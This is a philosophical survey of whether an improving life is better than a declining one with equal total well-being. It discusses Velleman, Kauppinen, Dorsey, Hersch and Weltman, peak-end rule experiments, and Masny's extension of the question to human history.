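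No system of weights can meet this challenge, because Rise and Windfall have the same levels in the same order. A larger multiplier for an 8 that the person has earned would put Rise ahead, but that multiplier wouldn't depend on when the 8 came or on the levels around it. Choosing it would require knowing how the person came to succeed, which the defender of weights hoped to do without.

### Interests in good moments and in a good life

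It is hard to see how rearranging someone's good and bad times could benefit them if it gives them no additional benefit at any moment. The comparison with justice doesn't solve this problem. A fairer distribution can be good for a society without increasing the total benefit to its members, because the value of a society is distinct from the welfare of an individual. But a better arrangement of a life is supposed to be good for the person whose total benefit stays the same.

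Velleman's solution is that welfare has two dimensions. People have synchronic interests, in being well off at particular moments, and diachronic interests, in having good stretches of time and a good life as a whole. Rearranging the events of a life can serve a person's diachronic interests without changing the total of their momentary well-being.

Velleman argues that there is nothing strange about values that don't add up. A second egg roll adds less to a meal than the first, and an egg roll with plum sauce is worth more than the two are worth separately. The values would add up by definition if each item were measured by what it adds to the things already on the plate, but people don't measure momentary welfare that way. When they judge how well someone is doing now, they leave out how present events combine with earlier and later ones. Adding up such judgments is like multiplying the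 rarity of red hair by the rarity of a hot temper to find how rare hot-tempered redheads are, which gives the wrong answer if the two traits tend to go together.

Velleman thinks a person's welfare at a moment has independent authority, because people can't avoid living from one moment to the next. A judgment about the whole life therefore shouldn't correct it as if it were only a partial view. People also see their lives as wholes, and both points of view are part of what makes them the people they are, so what is good from either is really good for them. By contrast, he thinks a person's financial interests have no independent authority when they conflict with the person's overall interests at a given time.

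The philosopher Jeff McMahan objects that Velleman treats moments and periods differently without justification, and Kauppinen endorses his argument. Velleman allows later events to change the value of a ten-year period but not the value of a moment within it. But a moment of a life isn't a different kind of thing from a longer part of a life, so if later success can redeem a decade, it is unclear why it can't redeem an afternoon. Velleman can answer that people do judge the two differently, but McMahan could ask whether they are right to do so.

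Velleman's view also has surprising consequences for animals. He assumes that a cow can't think of itself as lasting through time and so can't care which sequence of moments it has. He also holds that nothing is intrinsically good for a creature that could never care about it. A cow's good and bad moments therefore don't add up to anything, not even zero, and death can't harm a cow by depriving it of more good moments. The view also implies that twenty years of pain, taken together, are no worse for a cow than twenty years of comfort, even though each moment of pain is worse than each moment of comfort. Readers who can't believe that have a reason to think that a creature's moments can add up even if it can't think about the total.

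### Whether enough happiness can make up for a bad turn of events

Any system of positive weights allows a large enough good in one period to make up for a loss in another. With multipliers of 1, 2 and 3, Fall scores 24 and Rise scores 36. If Fall's first period were 20 instead of 8, Fall would also score 36. Similarly, on Slote's view, enough childhood happiness would make up for a disastrous middle age, though the amount might have to be very large.

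Velleman doubts this. He thinks some turns in a life may be so bad that no amount of momentary welfare, before or after, could offset them. This would explain why he thinks even a very happy childhood leaves the value of a life almost entirely open. It would also explain why people see some wisdom in the story of Solon, the Athenian statesman who refused to call the wealthy king Croesus happy without knowing how his life would end.

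Strong irreducibility alone doesn't establish this. Suppose the value of a life were its total welfare plus 3 for every success that the person earned. Nobody could work out that value from the welfare levels alone, so it would be strongly irreducible. Yet a version of Windfall with four more points of welfare would be a better life than Rise, scoring 19 to Rise's 18. Without a system of weights, enough happiness isn't guaranteed to make up for a bad turn, but it still might. Velleman says only that some second-order goods "may not be exchangeable" for first-order ones. To show that some are not, he would need an example, and his own are not extreme enough, since a thousand years of happiness might well make up for one failed marriage.

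Nozick takes a more moderate position in *The Examined Life*, that a rising curve is worth some loss of happiness but perhaps not a vast one. He gives no formula, but a simple one would add half a point to the total for each point by which the last level exceeds the first, and subtract half a point for each point by which it falls short. Rise would then score 18 and Fall 12, and a life with the same drop as Fall would need more than six extra points of happiness to be better than Rise.

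Nozick describes this as a concern for the direction of a life's narrative, but he defends a preference about the curve, which is unhistorical by his own earlier test. He comes closer to a concern with events when he describes a person whose satisfactions all depend on undetected deceptions, such as critics who only pretend to admire the person's art. Few people would want that life for their children, whatever its curve. But it lacks contact with reality at each moment, not a connection between its earlier and later parts.

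### The pattern itself

Nozick doesn't explain why a rising curve should be worth any sacrifice, but the philosophers Joshua Glasgow and Frances Kamm both try to. In a passage that Dorsey quotes, Glasgow argues that losing welfare is itself bad for a person. If Dora loses someone she loves, the person's absence and her long sadness are bad for her, but so is being much worse off than she used to be. Kamm suggests that decline within a life emphasises how vulnerable its good things are, whereas if a life ends at its high point, only death brings the good to an end.

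Glasgow supports this with two possible years. One begins with unemployment and loneliness and ends with love and a good job, and the other runs in the opposite direction. The changes in both years come about by sheer luck, to exclude any story of effort and reward. Kauppinen shares the preference for the first year but doubts that the curve has anything to do with it. Readers naturally assume that the person wanted love and work all along, so the first year ends with success in those aims and the second with failure, even if luck decided both.

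Dorsey looks for cases where a rising curve has no such story behind it, and compares two weekends. In the first, someone enjoys watching a football game with a friend on Friday but drinks too much, feels terrible on Saturday and has only partly recovered by Sunday. In the second, the hangover comes on Friday, after drinking on Thursday, and the game is on Sunday. The highs and lows are equal, but the first weekend gets worse from Friday to Sunday while the second improves. Dorsey thinks neither weekend is better. Glasgow's account favours the second, as does Slote's weighting, at least on one reading.

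One reply is that shape matters across a lifetime but not across a weekend. Dorsey answers by imagining people whose whole lives last from Friday to Sunday. Glasgow instead accepts that the improving weekend is better. This is less implausible than Dorsey suggests, since so little welfare is at stake that a difference in value would be easy to overlook.

In Dorsey's next example, two people spend their lives attached to machines that stimulate pleasure. One machine increases the pleasure twice a year, and the other decreases it at the same rate from a high starting point, so the totals are equal. In a more realistic example, two people lead equally successful lives, but one gradually gets more pleasure from a weekly glass of wine and the other gradually gets less. Dorsey sees no reason to prefer the rising life in either case. The wine example is more convincing, because life on a pleasure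 machine is so empty that readers may not care about its shape only because they think little of the life itself.

Dorsey also compares two sporting careers. Jack McKeon, a baseball manager, won the World Series in his seventies after decades of moderate success. John Riggins, an American football player, was at his best in his early thirties and later became a sports broadcaster. Even if McKeon's welfare rose over his life and Riggins's fell, Dorsey thinks this gives no reason to prefer McKeon's life, because each man peaked at an age that suited his project. The example isn't enough to refute the view that a rising curve is always better, because readers can't be sure that they are judging the two curves and not just admiring two successful careers.

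### Success in worthwhile projects

If Dorsey is right, an improving life usually seems better because improvement is a sign of success in long-term projects. A project connects events that would otherwise be separate. Taking up tennis, practising, entering tournaments and winning them can all belong to the project of becoming a great player. An election victory contributes less to a life when it is part of a political career that ends in failure than when it is part of a successful one.

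Kauppinen has a more detailed theory. It starts from the observation that stories are about agents who pursue goals, meet obstacles and succeed or fail. The narrative value of an event is the product of three factors:

narrative value = contribution to the person's goals × value of those goals × how far the person deserves to succeed

A contribution can be negative, and it can help with goals the person adopts only later. Because of the second factor, a lifetime spent successfully counting blades of grass has little narrative value. The third factor concerns whether success is deserved, though not in the sense of moral merit. For Kauppinen, people deserve success to the extent that they use their abilities to bring it about, so intelligent effort counts for more than mere exertion. The narrative value of a life is the sum of the values of its events.

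Suppose someone works brilliantly on a mathematical problem and would have been the first to solve it if a meteor hadn't hit their house. If the meteor's contribution is −0.5, the value of the goal is 10 and the degree of desert is 0.8, the meteor's narrative value is −4. If the person had hardly tried, and their degree of desert was only 0.1, it would be −0.5. Multiplying by desert reflects the idea that the same accident is worse for someone who put more into the project. The figures are invented, and Kauppinen offers the formula as a rough guide to comparing lives, not as something anyone could calculate exactly.

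The theory easily distinguishes earned success from a windfall. Kauppinen takes an example from the philosopher Simon Keller, in which two people each try to write a novel. Bill finishes and publishes his, which brings him self-esteem and other benefits. Steve fails to finish, but wins the lottery, forgets about the novel and enjoys the same benefits. Only Bill's efforts contributed to his goal, so the first factor already puts him ahead. If both men had really been aiming at fame and self-esteem, Steve would also have reached his goal, but he would have deserved it less. Likewise, in the two marriages, the arguments and counselling sessions of the unhappy years contribute to later happiness only if the couple stay together.

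Kauppinen similarly argues that readers of Slote's example assume that the first politician's early struggles helped him succeed later and made the success more deserved, and perhaps that the second politician's easy triumph led to his fall. In his view, the order of the two periods would make no difference without those assumptions. This is a plausible account of how people read the example, but it means that the example supports the connection view only because of details Slote didn't include.

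Kauppinen credits the philosopher Elizabeth Harman with a case that is harder for the theory. One gay man lives through a change from exclusion to social acceptance, and another lives through the reverse. Neither man helps bring about the change, yet the first life seems preferable even if the totals are equal. Kauppinen tentatively suggests that a person who identifies with a group may share in its success or failure. But a defender of Glasgow's account can say more simply that one man's situation improved and the other's got worse.

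Other philosophers accept that something besides the curve matters but disagree about what it is. Dunkle (2021), in *Growth and the Shape of a Life*, argues that going from pauper to king seems better than going from king to pauper because the first life shows growth. On this view, growth is valuable and redemption is not, so the later success doesn't have to make the earlier hardship worthwhile. Bruckner, in *The Shape of a Life and Desire Satisfaction*, argues that a desire-satisfaction theory of welfare can explain everything others have found in such lives. On Bruckner's view, no shape has value independently of the person living the life, and the same shape can be good for one person and bad for another. Dorsey had rejected a related proposal because a dramatic recovery from failure seems good even for someone who wanted many particular things but had no desire about the overall direction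 of their life.

### Whether connections can count within each moment

The project-based accounts leave open whether the value of connections belongs to the moments of a life or only to the life as a whole. Dorsey argues that it can belong to the moments. Suppose someone wanders into a theatre full of athletes and is handed the Heisman Trophy, the annual award for the best player in American college football. That moment wouldn't be as good for the intruder as for a player who had worked for years to win the award. If past effort can raise the value of a present moment in this way, connections can matter even if the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments.

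Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, replies that the example shows too little. Addition can be saved only if connections affect a life solely through its moments. They must also work backwards in time, because later success is supposed to redeem earlier hardship. Brown imagines that the player who earned the trophy becomes so conceited that they lose all their friends at a party a year later. The player would then have been less well off when they received the trophy than anyone thought. In general, nobody could know how well a person was doing at any moment until that person's life was over.

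Brown also presents a dilemma about the original example of two lives with equal sums. If the equal levels already include the value of connections, the additive view implies that the lives are equally good and leaves the preference for the improving one unexplained. If the levels don't include it, adding it makes the sums unequal, so the example no longer compares lives with equal sums. Kauppinen distinguishes the value a moment would have in isolation from the value it has as part of a life. This distinction avoids the dilemma, because the two lives can have equal sums of the first and unequal sums of the second. Brown accepts that one can redescribe the example this way, but doing so means giving up Velleman's claim that the lives contain equal amounts of momentary welfare.

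Dorsey thinks little depends on the choice, since both methods can rank whole lives in the same order. But they can have different implications for what a person should do halfway through a life. The philosopher Ben Bradley objects to theories on which later events change the value of earlier moments, and Kauppinen discusses the objection using the example of a man who has been married for twenty years. If he leaves his wife for someone else, his future will be somewhat better. If he stays, the struggles of his marriage will have been worthwhile, and his life as a whole will be better. Bradley sees nothing imprudent in choosing the best available future, so it seems prudent for the man to leave, but also prudent to stay for the sake of his life as a whole.

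Kauppinen replies with an imaginary version of Martin Luther King who, in 1966, sells his name to advertisers and opens a theme park that undermines the civil rights movement. His last three years are happier than King's, but his life as a whole is worse, and a friend concerned only for his welfare might well have advised him against these choices. For less extreme cases, Kauppinen suggests that people may decide for themselves, within limits, how much weight to give their whole life and how much to give their future. One odd result is that when a husband who cares only about the future marries, it is in his interest to make sure he will never leave, although he knows that in twenty years leaving will be in his interest.

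## Whether the preference for an improving life can be explained away

Dorsey and Kauppinen think that people who prefer an improving life are usually responding to something else that makes it better, such as success in long-term projects. More sceptical philosophers think that two lives with the same total well-being are equally good, so they have to explain why so many people prefer the one that improves.

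### The two Benjamin Buttons

Hersch and Weltman (2025), in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, borrow Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who starts life as an old man and grows younger until he dies as an infant. They imagine a Backwards Button, who lives in this order, and a Forwards Button, who ages normally. At each stage of life the two do the same things and are equally well off, with 2 units of well-being in infancy, 5 in childhood, 10 in young adulthood, 15 in middle age and 20 in old age. Both lives total 52 units, but Forwards Button's improves throughout while Backwards Button's gets steadily worse.

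The fantasy helps because an ordinary life that starts at its peak is hard to imagine. Babies can't create great art or have adult relationships, but Backwards Button can be a celebrated actor from the start and lose interest in acting as he grows younger.

Someone might object that a person's early triumphs would be worth less because he couldn't have spent years working towards them. Hersch and Weltman answer with lives that don't build towards anything, such as lives of quiet religious contemplation or teaching children. With these examples, it is easier to accept that the improving and declining lives have equal totals. But the examples are also less useful against the connection view, because its defenders can agree that such lives are equally good whether they improve or decline.

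### Good things ahead and bad things behind

Hersch and Weltman trace the preference for Forwards Button to judgments that are reasonable in themselves but aren't about shape. One is that, at any moment, it is better to have good things ahead. The table shows how much well-being each Button still has to come.

| Time | Forwards Button | Backwards Button |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 52 | 52 |
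| After one stage | 50 | 32 |
| After two stages | 45 | 17 |
| After three stages | 35 | 7 |
| After four stages | 20 | 2 |

Once their lives are under way, Forwards Button always has more to look forward to. But someone can want a better future without wanting an upward slope. Suppose Backwards Button has lived through stages at 20, 15 and 10, and then gets 15 and 20 instead of 5 and 2. His life is V-shaped, with a total of 80. If Forwards Button's luck also reverses after the third stage, his levels are 2, 5, 10, 5 and 2, which total only 24. Even if Backwards Button just stayed at 10 for the last two stages, his total would be 65. At any moment it makes sense to want life to improve from there, and the extra well-being is enough to explain why.

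People also judge that it is better for bad things to be over. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a patient who wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether they had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most people would hope for the ten hours, although that means more pain in total. This bias towards the future favours the life of Forwards Button, whose worst times are behind him at every stage, over that of Backwards Button, whose worst times are still to come. Parfit thought such biases were hard to defend. Hersch and Weltman compare past suffering to a sunk cost, like the $50 someone has already spent on a theatre ticket, which should make no difference to whether they go to the show.

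Both explanations work well for someone living one of these lives. But as the first row of the table shows, before either life begins, each Button has 52 units ahead and nothing behind, so neither judgment favours either life. A bias towards one's own future therefore doesn't obviously explain a preference between two complete lives seen from outside. Masny makes the same point about human history.

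Readers may find it hard to judge a life from outside, however. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman asks them to consider two lives "that you might live", which invites them to imagine being partway through one. But in a later example he hides a politician's age to exclude this bias, and still expects the politician to prefer a success that completes a long climb.

Hersch and Weltman have a separate argument about the outside view. They imagine hearing Button's life story from someone who can't remember which way round he lived it. A listener who learned that he had good relationships and generally succeeded could already say with some confidence that his life was good. They also discuss Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life", whose narrator knows her future and chooses a path despite its tragic ending, because of the good that comes first. She sees her life as a whole and doesn't count the sad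 ending against it. Hersch and Weltman think that defenders of an upward slope need an argument against seeing a life this way.

The story shows that someone could coherently ignore the order of events, but not that they would be right to do so. The narrator's path also contains more good, so the story doesn't compare paths with equal totals. Most defenders of the shape view give shape only limited weight and could therefore make the same choice.

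### Whether anyone should want a worse beginning

A flat life becomes a rising one if its later years are improved or its earlier ones are spoiled. If an upward slope is valuable, there should be some reason to spoil the earlier years. Hersch and Weltman imagine a genie who offers to replace five past years of suffering with five years of happiness. It would be strange for a happy person to refuse because the change would flatten their life's upward curve.

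Fletcher gives a similar example in *All's Well That Ends Well?*. A successful old person who lost all memory of the first half of their life in an accident hires someone to find out what those years were like. The investigator reports the "good news" that they were horrible, so the person's life has improved. Fletcher sees no reason to welcome this news, or for parents to move to a slightly duller town so that their child's life will start out slightly worse and then improve.

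Those who think a life's slope matters can answer that the lost happiness outweighs the benefit of a better shape. Glasgow, who thinks losses are bad in themselves, suggests that the value of a slope may always be smaller than the difference in welfare between its two ends. Fletcher finds this ad hoc, because it would be a striking coincidence if even the smallest loss of happiness always outweighed the value of a better shape.

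But the simple formula for Nozick's view, which adds a bonus of half a point for every point by which the last level exceeds the first, gives this result without any coincidence. A life at 8, 8 and 8 scores 24. Lowering the first level to 7 reduces the sum to 23 and adds a bonus of half a point, so the life scores 23.5. The bonus offsets only half of any such cut, however small. The formula still ranks Rise (2, 5, 8) above Fall (8, 5, 2).

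The formula doesn't fully answer Fletcher, because it implies that a horrible childhood has something in its favour, even if its disadvantages are greater. People who find nothing to welcome in the investigator's news have a reason to doubt that slopes matter in themselves.

Hersch and Weltman also challenge Glasgow's claim about losses, arguing that missing out on something good can be as regrettable as losing it. Someone who misses out on their dream job may regret it for years, even if their life keeps improving in other ways. Forwards Button starts at 2, while Backwards Button starts at 20, so Forwards Button misses out on exactly as much early well-being as Backwards Button later loses. Glasgow could reply that losing a friend is worse than never having met them, but Hersch and Weltman could say that the grief explains the difference.

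Fletcher argues that well-being at the end of a life counts for more than well-being at any other time, and he doesn't conclude that the preference for an improving life is a mistake. The simplest version of his view adds the last level of well-being to the sum of all the levels. This ranks Rise above Fall and gives no one a reason to make a childhood worse. It also applies to children with illnesses that drastically shorten their lives. Fletcher thinks it is better for such a child's life to improve than to get worse, and long-term projects can't explain why.

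Fletcher's direct evidence includes a choice between two vets. One gives dogs a painful vaccination halfway through life and a painless death, and the other gives a painless vaccination and a painful death. Fletcher thinks a dog's owner has some reason to choose the first vet, even though the dog would immediately forget the pain of the vaccination. If he is right, endings matter even for animals that can't think about their lives as wholes, which Velleman would deny.

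### Feldman's hedonist reply

Hedonists think a life is good for a person only to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Hersch and Weltman describe a dilemma that the hedonist Fred Feldman poses about two people with lives like the Buttons'. If they notice the direction of their lives and feel pleased or upset about it, those feelings already count as pleasure or pain. If they don't notice, it is hard to believe that the direction affects how well their lives go.

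Feldman suggests that people who prefer the improving life may be confusing the pleasure of contemplating it with the pleasure of living it, or a life that makes the world better with one that is better for the person living it. He also considers a view on which some things are more worthy of pleasure than others. A person who enjoyed their life's improvement might then be better off than someone who took equal pleasure in something less worthy. But the improvement would benefit them only through their enjoyment of it.

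Feldman's dilemma omits a third possibility. Someone might notice and care that their life was getting worse but have other pleasures that exactly made up for the disappointment. Velleman's stipulation that the two lives contain equal momentary well-being allows for this. Feldman can still call the lives equally good, but he can't support that answer by saying that nobody noticed their life getting better or worse.

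On Feldman's view, Velleman's two marriages are also equally good. The spouse who saves a marriage may feel proud of it, but once something equally pleasant in the other life balances that pride, redeeming the unhappy years adds no further value. *Do Good Lives Make Good Stories?* offers a different explanation, that the couple who stay together learn from their mistakes, and wisdom is good for them whether or not it belongs to a story. Velleman could remove that difference too, by letting the person in the other life gain equal wisdom elsewhere. Some readers would still prefer the life in which the marriage is saved, and a sceptic would have to tell them that nothing makes it better.

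### Whether a benefit has to come at some time

If the shape of a life is good for someone, it is hard to say when they benefit from it. Campbell (2015), in *When the Shape of a Life Matters*, distinguishes two curves that people might have in mind. One tracks basic goods such as happiness and knowledge. The other tracks overall momentary well-being, which includes everything good or bad for the person at the time.

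Campbell accepts that an upward slope in the first curve can be good for a person, and thinks it can be so at particular times. If people knew that a happy child's life would get steadily worse, they could reasonably call the child unfortunate already, though only in that respect. Similarly, a law student who will never qualify may be wasting her efforts now, even though nobody can know it yet. Campbell therefore rejects Velleman's claim that present well-being depends only on present circumstances.

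He is much more doubtful about the second curve. Suppose it is good for a person to have exactly the same well-being curve as Charlie Chaplin, and that Chaplin received this benefit at a particular time. If his curve already included the benefit, then having that curve was part of what gave him that curve. If it didn't, adding the benefit would change the curve, and he would no longer have the one that was supposed to benefit him. So the benefit could not belong to any particular time.

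Campbell imagines a trusted source sending someone a note about a terrible timeless harm, one that is bad for them but not at any moment. The recipient might be distraught at first, but stop worrying after realising that the harm wasn't bad yesterday, isn't bad today and won't be bad tomorrow. Serious harms aren't usually so easy to ignore, so Campbell doubts that the idea of a timeless harm makes sense.

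This argument may also rule out the badness of an early death. On the additive view, dying at forty can be a serious misfortune because it makes the life's total smaller, yet there may be no moment at which the dead person is worse off. Campbell recognises that death raises the same puzzle. Anyone who thinks an early death can be bad without being bad at a particular time has little reason to deny, on this ground alone, that the shape of a life matters.

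On Campbell's position, improvement in happiness and achievement can still make a life better. But if that improvement also raises well-being at particular times, the improving and declining lives don't have equal sums of well-being. Velleman's example then no longer counts against the additive view in its broader sense, although it still counts against adding up only the basic goods.

Bramble, in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, denies that anyone has a level of well-being at a moment or over a period, and holds that only whole lives can go well or badly for a person. If that is true, a life has neither a curve of well-being nor a sum of well-being over time, so the shape view and the additive view both fail.

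### Building the past into each moment

Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, try to keep the sum while accounting for much of what Velleman cares about. They make a person's well-being at each moment depend on three things:

1. What the moment contains apart from its relation to the past and future, such as pleasure.
2. What it is worth in light of the past. A Nobel Prize, for instance, may be worth more to someone who worked hard for it, even if they never think about the work.
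3. What the person can expect from the future. Depending on the theory of well-being, this may mean their actual expectations or the ones it would be reasonable for them to have.

The value of a life is the sum of these momentary values. Rearranging a life changes what has happened before each moment and what the person can expect next, so the momentary values may change too. Hersch and Weltman therefore suggest that it may be impossible to reverse a life's slope without changing its total. Their later argument about the Buttons assumes that it is possible. The two papers don't contradict each other, because the earlier one allows for either answer. But the earlier reply explains why an improving life could be better, while the later one explains why it could seem better without being so.

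The earlier proposal deals easily with Windfall, which has the same levels as Rise but ends with an unearned success. If the last period is one point better when its success is earned, Rise totals 16 and Windfall stays at 15. The later years of the marriage that recovers could also be worth more because of the couple's earlier struggles. If so, Velleman's stipulation that the lives contain equal momentary well-being would be false.

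Hersch and Weltman, in turn, deny that success can change the value of the years before it. Suppose two athletes train equally hard and have equally good prospects, but one loses the championship through a freak accident. Kauppinen would say that the winner's training was worth more. Hersch and Weltman think the training was equally valuable for both, just as bad luck doesn't make a sensible investment foolish, and that the winner is better off only from the victory onwards.

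Their view also has trouble accounting for events after a person's death. In Dorsey's example, the physicist Albert dies a year before finishing his life's work, and his student Joan completes it for him. Hersch and Weltman say that Albert benefited while alive from the reasonable expectation that someone would finish it. They accept that if an unpredictable accident had destroyed the project instead, their view couldn't count this as a harm to his life, unless people can have well-being after they die.

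This theory may no longer treat moments as self-contained. Hersch and Weltman say that an actor who wins an award after decades of obscurity benefits from a present fact, that of having struggled in the past. But for every past event, there is a present fact that it happened. If such facts count, a person's level of well-being at any time can depend on their entire history so far. The theory keeps the additive formula, but nobody could calculate the levels without knowing how earlier events led to later ones, which is a large part of what defenders of the connection view wanted.

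### Experiments on improving sequences

People also prefer improvement in smaller matters. In a 1991 survey by George Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman, 83% of respondents preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. The totals are the same, but the falling salary is financially better, because a worker could save some of the larger early payments and earn interest.

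In 1993, Loewenstein and Prelec developed a model that included a preference for improvement and a desire to spread good things evenly over time, two motives that standard economic models then left out. In their best-known example, 86% of the students they asked preferred dinner at a fancy French restaurant to dinner at a local Greek one. Of those students, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they could have both dinners, a month apart, 57% chose to have the French one second. People may be impatient for a single treat but save it for later when it is part of a series.

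These choices concern money and meals, which are not the same as welfare. Loewenstein and Prelec suggested that people get used to what they have and experience changes as gains or losses. If so, a rising salary could make someone happier over the five years than a falling one, and an additive theorist would also recommend the rising salary. The results show that people often prefer improvement, but not that they would still prefer it if both sequences made them equally happy.

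### Experiments on pain and endings

Experiments on pain are a harder test of people's judgments. In 1993, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When the students had to repeat one of the trials, 69% chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

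Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in 154 patients having colonoscopies, which were then often painful. Patients' overall ratings afterwards depended mainly on the worst pain and the pain at the end, and hardly at all on how long the procedure lasted. Psychologists call these findings the peak-end rule and duration neglect. In a later randomised trial with 682 patients, doctors gave some patients a less painful ending by leaving the instrument in place for a short time after the examination. Those patients rated the whole experience as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9 for the others.

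Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, extended this research to whole lives in three studies. Participants read about an invented person and rated how desirable that person's life was. In one example, a woman called Jen had a very happy life and either died suddenly, at 30 or 60, or lived five more years that were pleasant but less happy. Participants largely ignored how long she lived and rated her life lower with the extra years. Diener and his colleagues called this the James Dean effect, after the actor who died young. They also found that a terrible life seemed more desirable if it continued for years that were bad but less terrible, and they named this effect after the writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn. Moderately good or bad years made less difference in the middle of a life than at the end.

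Fletcher's theory can produce the same rankings if it gives endings enough weight. Suppose a life lasts 30 years at level 10, and the final level counts k extra times. Its value is 300 + 10k. Adding five years at level 5 makes the value 325 + 5k, so the longer life is worse whenever k is greater than 5. If k is 1, the longer life is better, by 330 to 310. Fletcher needs only a small extra weight to explain why an improving life is better than a declining one with the same total, so he doesn't have to accept the James Dean effect. But the experiments give him a reason to worry that people's strong feelings about endings reflect a general habit of judgment.

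### What the experiments count against

Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false, since there is also a psychological explanation for why people believe that two plus two is four. An explanation weakens the evidence for a belief only if the same process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. The peak-end rule looks like such a process, because it leads people to choose more pain over less when the extra pain brings them no benefit.

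Unlike the longer cold-water trial, neither Rise nor Fall contains everything in the other plus something bad, so nobody can show in the same way that preferring Rise is a mistake. Calling it a mistake because the totals are equal would assume the additive view. Still, the peak-end rule predicts the preference for Rise, because the average of the best and last levels is 8 for Rise and 5 for Fall. The preference is therefore weaker evidence for the shape view than it first appears.

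The same rule gives Dip (5, 2, 8) and Windfall a score of 8, because they have the same highest and last levels as Rise, so it can't explain why anyone would rank Rise above either of them. The preference for earned success over luck is the hardest to attribute to this habit, because Rise and Windfall have identical curves. The experiments therefore count much more strongly against a bare preference for good endings than against the connection view.

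Some people will still prefer Rise to Fall after they have checked the totals and thought about the peak-end rule. Their preference deserves some weight, but surviving a direct comparison isn't enough to establish a judgment. Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that participants who judged both versions of Jen's life still rated it as worse with the five extra years. A preference is more credible if people can give a reason for it that doesn't depend on the ending, such as whether years of work led to anything.

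The participants were rating the complete life of someone else, Jen, so their own futures were not at stake, but the ending still had a large effect on their ratings. Someone who judges a finished history from outside may escape the bias towards the future but still give too much weight to how it ends.

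## Whether the argument carries over from one life to many generations

The debate about improving and declining lives concerns one person at a time. A history of humanity contains billions of lives, and nobody lives through more than a small part of it. Masny asks whether the preference for improvement, and philosophers' explanations for it, still apply when the good and bad periods belong to different people.

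### Improvement and Decline

Masny's two histories, Improvement and Decline, are equally long and are permutations of each other. They could even contain exactly the same people, each equally well off in both histories but living at different times. If one person stands for each generation, the levels might be:

| | Improvement | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | Ana, 2 | Cara, 8 |
| Second generation | Ben, 5 | Ben, 5 |
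| Third generation | Cara, 8 | Ana, 2 |

Masny thinks many people still judge Improvement to be better, and would hope to discover that any civilisation, even an extraterrestrial one, had improved over time. This is more puzzling than the same judgment about a life. Someone who prefers an improving life can say that it is better for the person living it, but Improvement isn't better for Ana, Ben or Cara.

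People often talk about humanity as if it were a single person, which may make the two judgments seem more alike than they are. Masny quotes Ord's comparison, in which the million years a typical mammal species survives correspond to a human life of eighty years, and humanity is about sixteen years old.

The philosopher Franz Brentano (1838–1917) had already proposed a general principle that would favour Improvement. He held that progress from worse to better is itself a good, which he called *bonum progressionis*, the good of progression. His theory of value suggests how he would defend this principle. According to *Brentano's Case for Optimism* (Dewalque 2019), Brentano thought that people can experience a preference as evidently correct, much as they can find a judgment evidently true. He tested such claims by imagining creatures with the opposite attitude. If they enjoyed smells that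 humans find disgusting, that would be a matter of taste, but if they loved error and hated knowledge, something would be wrong with them.

To apply the same test to progress, we would imagine creatures who prefer a history that gets worse to one that gets better, when both contain the same total good. Their preference may seem odd, but it isn't obviously as perverse as a love of error. Brentano's followers disagreed about how far the principle extends. Dewalque reports that Georg Katkov, writing in 1934, thought it held only for the existence of an individual.

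### Generations that never meet

Masny tests three explanations of the preference for an improving life by applying them to humanity. Slote's explanation is that good things count for more when they come later. Kamm's is that an improving pattern is good in itself. Velleman's is that value depends on how events are connected, for instance whether people learn from misfortunes and whether their efforts succeed.

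Applied to generations, Slote's explanation has the awkward consequence that some people's welfare counts for more just because they were born later. With multipliers of 1, 2 and 3 for the three generations, relieving a pain in the third would do three times as much good as relieving an equal pain in the first. Within a single life, by contrast, the extra weight goes to the person's own later years.

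The philosopher Johann Frick, writing about human extinction, imagined a world in which people live like mayflies. Each generation lays eggs and vanishes without a trace before the next hatches. Masny adds that natural conditions determine how well each generation lives. In one version of this world, storms, earthquakes and eruptions become rarer, so each generation is better off than the one before. In the other, they become more common. Slote's and Kamm's explanations both imply that the improving version is better, but Masny thinks the two are equally good because no generation affects another.

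A defender of Kamm's explanation could restrict it to generations that influence one another. Masny considers this ad hoc and doubts that Kamm would accept it, because she thinks an upward slope makes a life better even when the bad times don't cause the good ones, as when someone wins the lottery after a bad marriage. The defender would then have to explain why causal connections matter in histories but not in lives.

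One possible explanation is that a pattern matters only if its parts belong to the same thing. A bad marriage and a lottery win belong to the same life because they happen to the same person. Nothing comparable joins generations that never meet, so the mayfly world may not have a single history. If ten people lived on ten separate islands, and each was slightly happier than the person on the next island to the west, few would think the eastward improvement had any value. If this explanation is right, the mayfly case shows only that generations must be connected in some way for their pattern to matter.

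### A history in which only the food changes

That reply doesn't help with Masny's next case, in which the generations share languages, traditions, works of art and scientific projects. These all remain stable, and only people's enjoyment of their food changes. In one history, fruit and vegetables are bland at first and become more delicious over the centuries, while in the other they become blander. Masny again thinks the two histories are equally good, although Slote's and Kamm's explanations imply that the first is better.

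The difference in pleasure doesn't have to be small, since food is a large part of most people's lives. Even so, the example may seem convincing partly because the taste of vegetables is a trivial subject for a history of humanity. Suppose instead that everyone has a painful chronic disease, which grows milder over the centuries in one history and more severe in the other, without anyone doing anything about it. Some readers who don't care when the vegetables were tastiest may still prefer the history in which the pain fades. If so, their indifference in the first example is due more to its being about food than to a general indifference to patterns.

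Kamm's defenders could also say that patterns matter only in goods other than pleasure, such as justice or knowledge. Masny replies that they would have to justify this restriction, and that it wouldn't deal with mayfly generations that became steadily more just without influencing one another. Adding the requirement that generations be connected would deal with both cases, but it would make the principle much narrower than Brentano's.

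### Equality found and equality lost

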